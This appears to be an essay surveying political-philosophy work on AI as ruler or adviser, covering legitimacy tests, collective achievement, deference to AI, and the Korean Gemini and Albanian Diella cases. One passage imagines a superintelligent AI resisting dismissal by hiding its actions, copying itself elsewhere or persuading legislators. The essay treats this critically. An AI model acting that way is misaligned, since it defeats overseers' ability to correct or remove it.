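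Other republicans don't think domination requires a dominator. Sparks and Jayaram cite the philosopher Dorothea Gädeke, who imagines an armed mugger in a park in a sexist society. He could overpower men as easily as women, but men aren't dominated, because the authorities would punish him for attacking them. Domination comes from the rules that give women a lower standing. On this account, it doesn't matter whether an AI has a will. An AI that treated all citizens alike might not dominate anyone, but one that inherited a prejudice and wrote it into law would, even if it weren't an agent.

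### Six tests for a superintelligent official

Rost asks what happens to such safeguards when the ruler is far more capable than anyone who is supposed to control it. His case is deliberately mild. He imagines a superintelligent system with a limited job, such as checking that countries comply with a treaty. Human governments keep all other powers, can suspend or dissolve the system, and must regularly renew its mandate. He also assumes that it at least tries to do its job. He then applies six tests, mostly drawn from work on institutions such as central banks and the European Commission:

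| Test | What it asks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Can its power be justified in terms citizens can assess? | Fails; needs new theory |
| Accountability | Can others inspect, question and sanction it? | Depends on technical progress |
| Corrigibility | Can people correct it or shut it down? | Depends on technical progress |
| Non-domination | Can people effectively contest and control it? | Fails; needs new theory |
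| Subsidiarity | Does it do only what lower levels of government can't? | Fails; better design might help |
| Resilience | Can government carry on if it breaks down? | Fails; better design might help |

Rost calls the four failures structural because they come from the gap in capability or from relying on a single system, so a better version of that system would not remove them. He thinks two of them look repairable. Subsidiarity fails because a successful system tends to acquire more work. Legislatures give it more tasks because it did the first ones well, or it exceeds its mandate in a crisis and people are too grateful to object. The boundaries of its job may also be vague. A carbon tax, for example, affects heating, trade and health. Independent courts could enforce clearer limits. Resilience fails because everything depends on one system. Using several AIs that check one another could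 reduce that danger.

Rost sees no comparable repair for the other two. The usual remedy for domination is to reform an institution or replace its officials, but this doesn't work if the domination comes from the ruler being so much more capable than its overseers. And citizens can't judge whether the reasons for a decision are acceptable if those reasons depend on thinking that no human could follow. He distinguishes this from ordinary secrecy. When Wisconsin courts used a commercial program called COMPAS to help assess offenders, the developer kept its workings hidden by claiming them as a trade secret. Disclosure would have solved that problem, but it wouldn't help people understand a superintelligence.

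Rost's most original point is that the safeguards would start to fail together. If a central bank explains its decisions badly, legislators can still see whether prices are stable, so one weak check doesn't disable the others. But if parliament can't follow an AI's reasons for a $140 tax, it can't tell whether the AI's answers at a hearing are any good, and so has no sound basis for deciding whether to overrule it. Legitimacy, accountability and non-domination all depend on people's ability to evaluate the ruler for themselves, so losing that ability weakens all three.

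### Do rulers and ruled have to be comparable?

Rost concludes that theorists of government have always assumed "cognitive comparability", a rough similarity between the minds of those who govern and those they govern. He is surely right that they have had no reason to think about anything else. But part of his conclusion follows from his definitions. He calls a gap in capability "radical" once overseers can no longer evaluate the ruler well enough to keep the usual safeguards working, so the safeguards fail by definition when the gap is radical. Whether a particular AI has passed that point is still an open question, and it could have done so for decisions about war but not for forecasts of steel exports.

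Rost does answer a related objection, that tests taken from democratic theory were bound to give a result against AI. He points out that the same tests give mixed results for existing institutions. This shows that the tests aren't biased against every powerful body, but it doesn't establish when a gap becomes radical.

Citizens may also need less understanding than he suggests. People can often check an answer they could never have found, as when mathematicians follow a proof that none of them would have thought of. Public justification requires citizens to be able to assess the reasons for a law, not to repeat the thinking that led to it. Rost objects that an AI limited to reasoning humans can understand would lose its advantage. This would be true of some decisions, but an AI that found a better tax design and could explain why it was better would keep much of its advantage.

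Non-domination may require even less understanding, because people can control a ruler without judging it well. Voters who throw out a government over bad weather have judged it badly, but they have still shown that they can remove it. Likewise, a parliament could dismiss an AI for a foolish reason. If the dismissal took effect and the AI could do nothing to prevent it, the AI would not have dominated the citizens, even if it was much cleverer than they were.

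But a much cleverer system might prevent its dismissal. It could hide what it was doing, copy itself elsewhere or persuade members of parliament not to worry. If it could deceive them at will, it would already dominate them by Pettit's definition, since deception is a form of interference. A gap in capability is therefore dangerous mainly because it could let the AI defeat attempts to stop it. This makes corrigibility more important than it is in Rost's classification. He thinks non-domination needs new political theory, but if engineers could build an AI that could not resist or subvert its dismissal, the existing theory might be enough. He also reports that nobody has yet shown how to do this for a system so much more capable than its overseers.

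## What would be lost if an AI ruled well?

Suppose engineers solve that problem, and an AI takes office that will step down as soon as voters tell it to. It sets the carbon tax and every other policy, decides better than any parliament would, and favours no group. After thirty years, nobody has tried to dismiss it. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* separates instrumental reasons against letting experts decide, which concern bad results, from non-instrumental reasons, which would hold even if the results were good. The instrumental reasons don't apply to this AI, because its results are good. Its citizens also have little reason to complain of hierarchy or domination, because they are one another's equals and can remove it.

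Turning down such an AI would mean losing some benefits. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* points out that an AI could control the movement of every vehicle on the road, while the police can only enforce traffic laws. It argues that if AI distributed the burdens and benefits of living together better than human institutions do, and everyone affected had good reason to accept the outcome, refusing to let it do so would be hard to justify.

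Slater (2025), in *Political Decision-making, Lottocracy, and AI*, imagines a system much like this one and names it Landru, after a computer in *Star Trek*. Landru draws on the wishes of the whole population, and people generally agree that its policies are far better than the politicians' were. Eventually a referendum puts it in charge of everything. Slater is responding to Alexander Guerrero, who would replace elected parliaments with panels of about 300 randomly chosen citizens, each covering one subject. Guerrero argues that these panels would follow public opinion more closely and govern better. Slater points out that if only those two things mattered, Landru would be better still. Anyone who is uneasy about Landru must therefore think that something else matters too.

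### Collective moral achievement

The philosopher Sean Donahue argues in *AI rule and a fundamental objection to epistocracy* that the most popular objections to epistocracy don't apply to rule by an AI. That is plausible for the AI in this example, since nobody can complain that a neighbour got an extra vote or that the rulers come from a privileged class. Donahue uses this result against epistocracy. If rule by the best judge is still objectionable when the judge has none of the usual human failings, the fault must lie in epistocracy itself. His argument is roughly this:

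1. A people, as distinct from the individuals in it, should have adequate opportunity to develop a record of meaningful moral achievement.
2. No form of epistocracy provides that opportunity, however reliably its rulers decide.
3. Epistocracy is therefore fundamentally flawed, even when the ruler is an AI.

Individuals could still achieve a great deal under the AI, such as nursing a dying neighbour or exposing a dangerous factory. But citizens couldn't end an injustice together by changing the law. Imagine two countries that allow child labour. In one, campaigners spend twenty years gathering evidence and persuading parents who need the wages, until parliament bans it. In the other, an AI bans it on its first day in office. Children are much better off in the second country, but only the people of the first can be proud of having ended child labour themselves.

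The objection is that AI rule would take away a people's opportunity to make its own laws just, so it holds even if a democracy uses that opportunity badly. A people that kept child labour legal would be responsible for that failure. Failure has to be possible, because a people can't take credit for just laws if nothing it did could have made those laws unjust.

Citizens do seem to care about such a record. They can be proud that their country abolished slavery and ashamed that it ever practised it, even though both happened before they were born. This gives them a reason to value democracy that doesn't depend on voters deciding well, so that reason doesn't weaken as AI improves.

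However, a people may not be the kind of thing that can achieve anything. Estlund writes in *Epistocratic Paternalism* that philosophers haven't settled whether a collective can be a genuine agent. Even if it can, he adds, it might not matter morally apart from its members. The objection is easier to defend as a claim about what members gain from a shared success, such as the pride a cellist can take in a symphony she couldn't perform alone. But then some citizens gain much more than others. Those who voted to keep child labour contributed nothing to the ban, and neither did those born after it.

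Some forms of epistocracy also seem to leave room for collective achievement. Under Mill's scheme, nearly everyone votes. If professors with several votes and labourers with one ended child labour, they would surely have achieved something together. The objection is much stronger against rule by an AI or a small council than against Mill's scheme.

### Is choosing a good ruler an achievement?

Perhaps the people's achievement was putting the AI in charge. They might have admitted that they had kept fuel cheap for decades at the expense of future generations, tested several systems and voted to hand power to the best one. That would take honesty and self-restraint. We admire a gambler who has himself banned from every casino in the country, even though it is the doormen who then keep him out.

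But this is only one achievement, and Donahue is concerned with a record of them. Later generations would inherit the AI. They could vote to keep it, but keeping a ruler that has never let anyone down takes no courage. Similarly, a football club's owner who hires a brilliant manager deserves some credit for the championships that follow, but her daughter, who merely keeps him on, deserves very little.

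A people that takes an AI's good advice can claim much more credit than one that an AI rules. Suppose an AI shows parliament what a $90 carbon tax would do, and parliament enacts it although it will cost its voters money. The credit still belongs to parliament and the voters, because working out what is right is often easier than doing it. Likewise, a woman who gives her brother a kidney has achieved just as much if a doctor told her he needed one.

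Donahue says his objection provides guidance on using digital technology in politics, however good the technology becomes at finding correct decisions. Presumably, it supports using systems that inform a people's choices over systems that make them. It shouldn't require people to decide everything, since a nation's moral record doesn't depend on who makes routine decisions such as setting bus timetables.

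### What about the victims?

In the country that banned child labour by itself, children went on working for twenty years while the adults made moral progress. Those children could reasonably ask why they had to keep working for the sake of the adults' progress. Brennan objects in *The Right to a Competent Electorate* that voters impose their decisions on people who can't refuse them. His objection is especially strong when the reason for letting voters decide is what they themselves gain from deciding.

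A swimmer who holds a lifeguard back from a drowning child so that he can make the rescue himself wouldn't deserve much praise for succeeding. Similarly, a people that kept a better ruler out of office for the sake of its own moral record would damage that record.

One reply is that the people harmed by a delayed reform are sometimes among those who achieve it. Workers who win an eight-hour day by organising may value having won it, and might prefer that to getting it from an AI five years earlier. They are entitled to accept the delay for themselves, but not on behalf of child labourers or people abroad whose homes will flood because a carbon tax came late.

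### Laws that people can call their own

People may want to make the rules they live under, even rules they take no pride in, such as parking regulations. Lechterman had this in mind when he suggested that citizens might feel alienated under an AI's laws. Slater gives the example of an assistant who orders new furniture without asking. The employer can feel wronged even if she would have ordered the same furniture. If she had told the assistant to make all such decisions, she wouldn't be wronged, but she might still feel that something was missing because she hadn't decided. Slater connects this with the idea that autonomous people author their own lives, and he thinks the same can be true of groups.

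Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, deny that there is a single collective will for a machine to discover. Their argument challenges supporters who might defend an AI ruler by saying that it surveys everyone daily and enacts what they want. They recall Isaac Asimov's story *Franchise*, in which a computer briefly interviews one "voter of the year" and then decides who will run the country. Every poll, election or AI summary produces a picture of what the public wants that depends on choices about whom to ask and how to combine the answers. They therefore think such pictures should guide citizens' choices but not settle them.

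Even if the AI could find out exactly what people wanted, some might not be satisfied. Rousseau thought that citizens remain free if the laws express the general will, which is part of each person's own will. Estlund notes that on this view, voting is only a way to discover the general will, and an oracle could in principle discover it instead. Anyone who would feel less free under the oracle must want to have helped make the laws, as well as wanting them to match her will.

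But a citizen may have little part in making her laws now. Earlier generations passed most of them, and her party may have lost every election of her life. She could at least argue and vote, and she might have won. Still, she would lose only a little authorship of the laws if an AI replaced parliament, and it would be hard to justify asking her to put up with unjust laws to keep it.

### Authorising a decision you don't understand

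Slater is mainly concerned that the public wouldn't authorise Landru's decisions. He thinks an autonomous society has to be responsible for its important policies, which means that its own choices bring them about and it is liable for their consequences. The public has to be involved regularly, because autonomy depends on how things go over a long period. A vote every fifty years on whether to keep Landru would hardly be enough. People also can't be responsible for a policy if they know nothing about what it is or why anyone favours it.

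By this standard, thirty years without a dismissal don't amount to authorisation. They suggest that people like the results, but not that people chose a carbon tax of $90.

Slater would accept laws drafted by an AI if it could explain why they were better than the alternatives and the public had a say on them, perhaps through a vote. Not everyone would need to follow the explanation directly, as long as some people could understand it and explain it to the rest. This is a reasonable standard. A patient can authorise heart surgery without understanding the surgeon's technique, if she knows what the operation is for, what could go wrong and what will happen if she refuses. Voters could know as much about a carbon tax. Existing democracies would also fail a much stricter standard, since few voters understand most of the laws their parliaments pass.

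Slater's solution lets voters reject whatever the AI proposes, so the AI drafts laws but doesn't rule. The solution doesn't help anyone who wants the AI to make the final decisions.

### Danaher's objection to opaque government

An earlier argument also made understanding essential. Danaher (2016), in *The Threat of Algocracy*, was writing about "algocracy", government organised around algorithms, and not about machines seizing power. He distinguishes the worry that such systems collect people's data secretly from the worry that they are opaque, meaning that people can't follow the basis for their decisions. His argument about opacity is short:

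1. Legitimate decision-making must allow people to participate in it and understand it.
2. Increasing reliance on algorithms limits both participation and understanding.
3. Reliance on algorithms therefore threatens legitimacy.

Danaher illustrates this with Amazon's warehouses. An algorithm assigns each item to whatever shelf has room, so very different products end up side by side. This is apparently far more efficient than grouping similar products. The workers know the system's purpose, but they can't find anything without an algorithm to plot their route. Danaher fears that public decision-making could become like this on a much larger scale.

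Suppose a tax office uses an algorithm to decide whom to investigate. Danaher thinks a state that respects its citizens as moral equals must let them examine and criticise the factors behind the choice, not just tell them that the algorithm picks the most likely evaders. They don't need to know every detail.

He doesn't conclude that governments should get rid of these systems. He thinks legitimacy depends on both results and procedures, so catching more tax evaders might make up for some loss of understanding. But he doubts that a government can easily get the benefits without the opacity. Human reviewers may be unable to follow the system, and if they can, everyone else has to trust the reviewers, which replaces rule by algorithms with rule by experts. Giving every citizen an AI assistant might not help either. In the human-computer chess teams of the time, top players could be at a disadvantage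 because they overruled the computer too often.

Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, replies that opacity makes a government illegitimate only because it leads to violations of the public's rights and of duties owed to the public. For example, an official who refuses a building permit without explanation may violate her duty to give reasons, and she makes it hard for the applicant to use his right of appeal because he doesn't know what to dispute. Volkov argues that algorithmic decision-makers don't seem to be bound by such duties and rights in the relevant sense, so the usual standards of legitimacy apply to them with less force. This doesn't show that rule by algorithms would be legitimate, but he concludes that its critics need new arguments.

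Volkov is right that opacity matters mainly for its consequences. But even if a machine can't owe anyone a reason, the people who put it in charge can. A company that replaces its safety manager with a computer program still owes its workers a safe factory. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) similarly attributes the failure to public authorities, or private bodies with public power, that can't connect a decision to the relevant facts and rules in a way those affected can follow. And the applicant keeps the right to appeal even if a machine refused the permit. Volkov's reply therefore works best for an AI that nobody controls. Voters who could dismiss an AI but keep it in office may owe an explanation to the people who lose out under its laws.

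### Would good explanations be enough?

That explanation may be hard to give. Taylor (2023) argues in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation* that the reasons for wanting a right to explanation require something that is difficult, if not impossible, to get from automated systems. Pamuk argues in *Beyond Transparency* that two common proposals promise to empower people but leave them dependent on others in problematic ways. One is to give people counterfactuals, such as telling a steelworks that it would have paid less tax with a cleaner furnace. The other is to make the system itself transparent. The steelworks learns from the counterfactual how to lower its tax but not whether the tax is fair, and a published model is useless to anyone who can't read it.

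Part of the difficulty comes from asking how the system reached its answer. The steelworks' owner mainly wants to know whether $90 is justified, and the AI could explain that without anyone reconstructing its calculations. It could set out how much damage a tonne of carbon does, why steelmakers shouldn't be exempt and who would bear the cost if they were. A judge's written reasons can justify a verdict even if the judge first reached it by instinct. But a very persuasive AI could make a bad reason sound good, so its explanations are worth little unless someone independent can check them.

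Good explanations that people could check would satisfy Danaher's demand for understanding, but not his demand for participation. The owner might understand the tax perfectly and still have had no part in setting it. Explanations would make it possible for the public to authorise the laws, but the public would still have to vote on them. Explanations would do even less to make the laws the people's own work or to give the people an achievement.

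### Deference without conditions

A patient usually defers to her doctor on certain conditions, and stops if the treatment makes her worse or the doctor turns up drunk. Deference to an AI that seemed wiser than everyone could become unconditional, because nobody would feel qualified to resist it. Revel and Pénigaud warn against relying too heavily even on AI summaries of public opinion, and an AI that governed well would invite much heavier reliance. Such reliance might undermine the social basis of self-respect, a term associated with Rawls for the social conditions that let people feel their aims and abilities are worth something.

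After thirty years of good AI rule, a citizen who found a $140 tax absurd would probably assume that she had missed something, and so would her neighbours. They could still dismiss the AI, and it would still obey them, but they might no longer be able to imagine a reason to dismiss it. Danaher similarly worries that people with AI assistants might passively receive wisdom and stop shaping their own lives.

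Deferring to a machine isn't always humiliating, though. People don't lose self-respect because a calculator multiplies faster, and they still enjoy chess although computers play it better. An AI wiser than everyone also wouldn't make anyone look inferior to other people, as failing a voting exam might. But someone who is bad at chess can still believe that her opinion matters when her country decides how to treat prisoners, and losing that belief would hurt much more than being worse than a computer at chess.

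Nobody can yet say whether this would happen, because no country has been governed this way. The nearest comparison may be people who believed they lived under God's law. They deferred to a judgment they thought perfect, and they don't seem to have lacked self-respect. But they could usually argue about what the law meant, whereas an AI could settle such arguments at once.

### How much injustice could these losses outweigh?

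Estlund reads Rawls as suggesting that an injustice is justified only if it prevents a worse one. If so, he notes, epistocracy could in principle be morally preferable to democracy. Any of these losses might justify keeping a parliament that sets the carbon tax at $70 when $90 would be slightly better, but none could justify letting voters start a war that would kill two million people abroad, and cases between these extremes are harder to judge.

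The wish to make the laws one lives under is probably the weakest reason, because each citizen's share in making them is so small. It could excuse some clumsy or wasteful laws, but not laws that seriously wrong anyone. Authorisation matters more, and requiring it need not do much harm if the AI can explain its proposals. It could justify leaving a mildly unfair tax in place for a year while voters considered a better one, but not keeping innocent people in prison for that year. Collective achievement could outweigh quite serious injustices if the victims wanted to end them themselves, but it counts for very little when the victims have no part in it.

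Of the things that might be lost, self-respect could justify tolerating the most injustice. If rule by an AI left nearly everyone feeling that their judgment was worthless, that would be a grave harm in itself, and avoiding it might be worth decades of moderately unfair taxes. But this harm is speculative, which makes it a poor reason to let the police go on torturing suspects when an AI would stop them.

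None of these values requires a people to make every decision itself. Slater says that autonomy comes in degrees and depends on making enough important decisions, and the same is probably true of achievement and self-respect. A country whose voters had repeatedly started unjust wars could therefore let an AI decide whether to go to war, while its people made most other decisions. They would lose a great deal, because learning to stop starting such wars would be one of the finest things they could do, but the people they would otherwise have invaded wouldn't have to wait for them to learn.

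## Does it help if officials or voters choose to follow the AI?

A country could let an AI decide whether it goes to war without giving the AI an office. Its prime minister could ask the AI before every conflict and always do what it recommended, while parliament went on voting as before. Nobody would have a duty to obey the AI, and voters could still vote the government out. Many people who would never accept an AI ruler might accept this. But if the prime minister never departs from the AI's advice, it is hard to say whether she is still ruling.

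### Believing the AI and obeying it

An official or voter may follow an AI's advice simply because she believes it. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, compares two ways of believing an AI that judges a subject more reliably than its user does. On the view he calls AI preemptionism, the AI's answer replaces the user's own reasons. He prefers a view on which the user adds the answer, as a weighty reason, to those she already has.

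The case for replacement comes from the AI's track record. Suppose the AI is right 90% of the time about whether a tax will meet its emissions target, and the minister is right 60% of the time. She will be right 90% of the time if she always adopts the AI's answer, but only 82.5% of the time if she follows her own opinion in a quarter of cases to feel that she is contributing.

Lange thinks this argument overlooks several dangers. A user who knows the AI has a good record may wrongly assume that it has already considered everything she knows. People who grow up trusting a bad authority find it hard to notice that it is bad. An AI can make this harder by shaping what they read and by not showing the hesitation that reveals a human expert's confusion. The user may also give up her own reasons for a belief without gaining new ones, like a doctor who accepts a diagnosis without knowing which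 features of the scan mattered. This last worry is weaker for systems that can explain their answers, provided the explanations are sound.

His own proposal is still quite deferential. A user should normally accept the answer of an AI with a well-established advantage, but hold back in four situations:

- The question lies outside the field in which people have tested the AI.
- There is evidence that the AI is biased or keeps making the same mistake.
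- A comparably reliable person or AI disagrees.
- The user knows something that the AI plausibly didn't consider, such as a steelworks' unannounced plan to close in March.

A government could therefore adopt an AI's answers for decades without violating Lange's rule, as long as somebody kept looking for these warning signs. With a carbon tax, an AI may have a tested record on emissions and energy prices, so a government that followed Lange could accept those forecasts almost automatically. But it would still have to think about the $90, because the AI has no such record on how much a poor household today should give up for people alive in 2100.

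Even complete preemption applies only to what people should believe, so a minister who is sure the AI is wrong about a $140 tax has no duty to the AI to enact the tax. If she enacts it anyway because her party promised to follow the AI, she is keeping a promise to voters.

### Is the government still deciding?

Legislators who follow an AI's advice can argue that they are still governing. They won the election, no law takes effect without their votes, and they could stop using the AI tomorrow. Leaders have always relied on advisers, but people complain when a leader relies too much on one. If a president did whatever her brother-in-law suggested, her opponents would say that he was running the country, and they would have a point even though he held no office.

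Formal power can also survive long after anyone expects its holder to use it. Every act of the British parliament needs the monarch's assent, and no monarch has refused it since 1708. The monarch could still legally refuse, but in practice parliament makes the laws. A parliament that passed every bill an AI proposed would be in much the same position as the monarch.

The comparison somewhat understates parliament's freedom to refuse, because a monarch who refused assent might well bring down the monarchy, whereas a parliament could reject the AI's bill and carry on. But it also makes following the AI look more democratic than it is, since the monarch gives way to people whom voters chose, and parliament would be giving way to a system that voters didn't choose.

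None of this affects the steelworks' duty to pay, which still comes from parliament's vote. But a voter can complain that the minister isn't doing her job. A court asks jurors to judge the evidence themselves. A juror who votes the way a clever friend tells her hasn't done that, even if the friend is right. A minister who campaigned on her own judgment and then handed every decision to an AI would be like that juror. A minister who told voters she would follow the AI has a better defence, because they elected her knowing that.

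Calling the AI an assistant doesn't settle the matter either. *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) summarises a chapter which argues that AI should help citizens and institutions organise their debates and should not replace human judgment. But a parliament that enacts the AI's figure every year can still describe itself as assisted, because humans cast the votes.

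### What voters already hand over

If it were wrong in itself to let somebody else decide, elected parliaments would be wrong too. Landa and Pevnick, in *Representative Democracy as Defensible Epistocracy*, define representative democracy partly by the leeway officials have between elections. They think it is a mistake to describe this as people ruling themselves, because it is the representatives who rule. They consider the arrangement a kind of epistocracy, though one that can escape the usual objections.

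They describe two ways it can produce competent rulers. The first is by giving officeholders good incentives. A single vote counts for far more in a legislature of 300 than in an electorate of ten million, so a legislator has a reason to study the question, and wanting to keep her seat gives her a reason to use her power for the public. Either incentive alone could fail. For example, a legislator with great power and no fear of losing it might just help her friends. The second way is by selection. Voters replace representatives who do badly, and under good electoral rules their mistakes should become rarer and smaller.

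Neither process requires citizens to agree beforehand about who is wise. Voters also have an easier task than legislators, because it is easier to see that the economy is doing badly than to know how to fix it. Landa and Pevnick stress that they are describing what well-designed institutions could achieve, and admit that many existing democracies fall well short.

Ministers who followed an AI would still be partly accountable, because voters could punish them for bad results. This would give them a reason to choose a good system and monitor it. Deference might even help. Landa and Pevnick concede that elections tempt officials to pander to voters' less informed opinions. A minister might cut a carbon tax just before an election even though she knew the cut was a mistake. A public promise to follow the AI would make this harder.

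But electoral incentives act on people who want to keep their jobs. The threat of losing an election can't make an AI study harder, and an AI that cared about staying in power would be more worrying than one that didn't. Following an AI also makes it harder to tell whom to blame. Landa and Pevnick point out that voters have trouble holding an official to account for a result that many others influenced. An AI adds another influence, and ministers can blame it without offending a colleague.

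Voters would lose the most choice if every party followed the same AI. A voter who wanted a $70 tax could help vote out the government and still get a $90 tax from its successor. Parties could each choose a different AI, but this might not restore much choice, because Barmettler found that models from different developers agreed with one another more than members of a single party did.

Central banks are a more encouraging precedent. Many governments have given them control of interest rates, partly because ministers would be tempted to make borrowing cheap before an election. A central bank usually has a narrow job and a target that anyone can check, such as 2% inflation. A legislature could give an AI an emissions target in the same way.

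Setting such a target gives people less control than it seems to. Landa and Pevnick imagine citizens who tell their legislators to minimise the loss of innocent life and get a bill that bans both handguns and abortion. People who see gun rights or abortion rights as ends in themselves will be appalled to see them treated as means. An AI told to cut emissions by 40% at the lowest cost might similarly empty a mining valley because nobody had listed the valley's survival among the aims.

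Giving an AI a narrow job has another drawback. Landa and Pevnick object to single-issue citizens' assemblies on the grounds that policies compete for the same money and affect one another, and that somebody has to make sure the same groups don't lose every time. The same objection applies to a single-issue AI, which might put a modest burden on rural households without taking into account that they had just lost their hospital and their bus service. An institution that considers all the issues together has to be able to overrule the AI, and in a democracy that institution is parliament.

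Courts are a harder case for the view that voters must be able to remove whoever decides, because in many countries voters can't remove judges. But judges rule only on the disputes that people bring, apply laws that others mostly wrote, and publish reasons that lawyers can attack on appeal. Having to give reasons partly makes up for the lack of elections. An AI that sets taxes would have no body of tax law that specifies the right rate, so voters would need more control over it than over a court.

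### Four tests for following an AI

These precedents suggest that before an elected government routinely follows an AI, it should have in place a limited mandate, a real ability to refuse, reasons that officials can defend, and the possibility of removal by voters.

Under a limited mandate, parliament decides in advance which questions the AI will answer. Lange's rule about untested fields gives a good reason for this. An AI's success with carbon taxes is weak evidence that it will judge prison sentences well. A government that extends the AI's role because the last extension went well may be relying on a record that doesn't cover the new task.

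Being able to refuse the AI's advice takes more than a legal right. A treasury that hasn't worked out a tax for twenty years may be free to reject the AI's figure but have nothing to put in its place. Lange says an advantage of his view is that it keeps people's expertise from wasting away, because they have to go on weighing their own reasons. A government could also have an auditor occasionally slip an absurd figure into the AI's advice to see whether anyone in the ministry objects before it reaches parliament, much as airports test their guards by sending fake weapons through the scanners.

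Officials also need to be able to defend what they do. If the steelworks' owner asks why the rate is $90, the answer "the AI recommended it" explains where the number came from but gives her no reason to think it fair. That sort of answer can be good enough for a forecast. A minister who says that the AI's estimates of emissions have been within 3% for ten years gives a good reason to rely on the next one. The minister can't cite a similar record on how to divide the burden between the steelworks and its customers, so she has to argue for that herself, much as Slater would require before the public could authorise the law.

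To remove a government, voters need a rival who would act differently, and they need to know what the government is doing. Landa and Pevnick argue that voters don't have to watch officials constantly if information is easy to get, because officials then behave as though someone might look. A government that consulted an AI in secret would disable this check, because voters couldn't easily find out what it was doing.

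### The president who asked Gemini

In October 2026 South Koreans argued about a much smaller use of AI. President Lee Jae Myung wanted the heads of two new bodies, the Serious Crimes Investigation Agency and the prosecution service, to attend Cabinet meetings, although heads of investigative bodies customarily had not. The agency's chief, Kim Ji-yong, attended on 20 October. Opposition politicians objected that the agency might have to investigate the president or his ministers.

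The next day Lee shared answers from Gemini, Google's AI assistant, in an X post headed "I asked Gemini". According to *Why Gemini is at the center of Korean politics* (Yi, 2026), the answers said that excluding the chiefs would contradict the Government Organization Act, which places both bodies under the president's authority. *President uses Gemini to defend plans to invite prosecution chiefs* (Son, 2026) reports that the post also cited the constitution, called the demand for exclusion "sophistry", and warned that it would put investigators and prosecutors beyond democratic control.

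Lee's opponents then asked Gemini themselves. Kim Jae-won of the People Power Party asked it whether attendance could undermine confidence in investigators' neutrality, and said it answered that this could make them look less independent. His colleague Yoon Sang-hyun told a parliamentary audit that Gemini had called regular attendance inappropriate. Na Kyung-won, who got a similar warning, accused the president of obtaining "a biased answer through a biased question". Others used Gemini to argue that Lee's criminal trials, on hold since he took office, should resume. Lee Jun-seok, a former leader of the small Reform Party, asked why the country shouldn't "just replace the president with Gemini".

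The president answered that he hadn't needed Gemini to tell him anything, and that he had cited it to show that his critics were contradicting basic logic and facts. His press secretary, Sung Ki-hong, said Lee had only checked facts about the law and had not asked an AI how to govern.

The chronology supports this defence. Yi notes that Lee had been calling for the chiefs to attend since January, so Gemini didn't make the decision nine months later. Lee had already made up his mind and cited the AI to support his position, which is less than consulting it. The press secretary's description doesn't fit the whole post, though. Whether a statute puts an agency under the president is a question of legal fact, but the post also addresses whether keeping the agency's chief out of a meeting would endanger democratic control, which is a political judgment.

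The two sides' answers don't necessarily conflict. A president can have the legal power to invite an investigator to Cabinet and still damage trust in the investigator by doing so. Lee asked about his powers and Kim Jae-won asked about public confidence, and each got support for the argument he was already making. Both sides had consulted the same AI, which weakens the hope that a shared AI would settle political disputes.

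Even wholesale deference to an AI leaves some power with officials, because somebody has to write the question. A minister who asks which tax would meet the emissions target most cheaply might get $140, while one who asks which tax poor households could bear might get $70. Either could adopt the answer unchanged and say that she had merely followed the AI. She would have kept a good deal of power while appearing to give it up, which eases the worry about rule by machine but worsens the one about accountability. Fixing the wording in advance would help only partly. *Lee showed how he uses AI. Trump isn't telling* (Han, 2026) cites two researchers, Danaé Metaxa and Alex Engler, who observe that chatbots can answer identical questions differently.

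Lee did at least show people what he had done, and within two days his critics had put questions to the same system and published what they found. Han contrasts this with Donald Trump, who told reporters that he uses AI but didn't want to say how. Other American politicians have been more open. Senator Tommy Tuberville said that he asks ChatGPT about subjects like Medicare on long drives, which is ordinary consultation. Representative Anna Paulina Luna had to defend her staff after text generated by Anthropic's Claude mistakenly ended up in the summary of an amendment to a defence bill. That may be closer to deference than anything Lee did, since anyone who read the summary carefully would probably have noticed the mistake.

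The computer scientist Joanna Bryson, whom a Korean journalist interviewed about the affair, thinks leaders should always say where their knowledge comes from so that others can check it. Bryson (2026) explains in *Can a president consult an AI oracle?* that a chatbot's cited source may not be what produced its answer, so people have to look up the source and see whether it supports the claim. For something difficult, she asks several independent models, preferably from different countries. A president could sensibly do the same, although models from different countries may be less independent than they look.

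### Albania's minister without powers

Albania appears to have gone much further, since in September 2025 its government gave an AI called Diella ministerial rank and the task of fighting corruption in public contracts. Diella began as a chatbot that a state agency built with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI, as Pérez (2026) recounts in *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción*. Thirty-nine opposition members of parliament asked the Constitutional Court to annul the relevant parts of two presidential decrees, arguing that these had created a new ministerial structure without a legal basis.

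The court rejected their request by a majority on 8 October 2026. The decrees remain in force, largely because they had so little legal effect. Albanian Daily News' *Albania's Constitutional Court Rejects Opposition Bid to Overturn 'Diella' Appointment* (2026) reports the court's view that using AI cannot create, expand, transfer or replace public powers. The court also found no constitutional office-holder whose appointment it could review. According to its statement in Epoka e Re's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e PD-së për 'ministren virtuale' Diella* (2026), the disputed wording could have a legal effect on the prime minister personally, but created no new powers or structures. Zëri's *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026) reported that the court published its final decision on 9 November.

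In law, then, Diella is a tool despite its title, and Albania doesn't have an AI in office. Its officials could still defer to the system wholesale. If they awarded every contract to the bidder it ranked first, they would be exercising their own powers, as the court requires, but its rankings would determine the winners. A court can decide who holds a power much more easily than it can make officials think before using it.

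Prime Minister Edi Rama told the United Nations in September 2026 that Albania had created Diella to make public services more accessible and the state more accountable, according to Zëri's *Rama* (2026). The same month, the Spanish news service EFE reported that the agency that developed Diella was under investigation for allegedly rigging tenders. The story, published in ABC Color as *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026), doesn't show that Diella rigged anything, and the allegations may prove false. But even if nobody can bribe Diella itself, the people who build and maintain it are as open to temptation as any other officials. An Albanian who suspects that a contract was unfair needs a person to hold responsible, and the ruling at least makes it hard for the prime minister to blame Diella instead.

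### Voting for an AI

Voters themselves might also choose to follow an AI, for example by electing one. Lechterman mentions a chatbot called Alisa that challenged Vladimir Putin for the Russian presidency in 2018, and a bot called SAM that developers in New Zealand built with similar intentions, though no such candidate had won when he was writing. He also describes a proposal by the physicist César Hidalgo to give every citizen a personal bot, trained on that citizen's opinions, which would negotiate laws with everyone else's bots. Lechterman worries that this would lose the skill that good politicians bring to negotiation and compromise.

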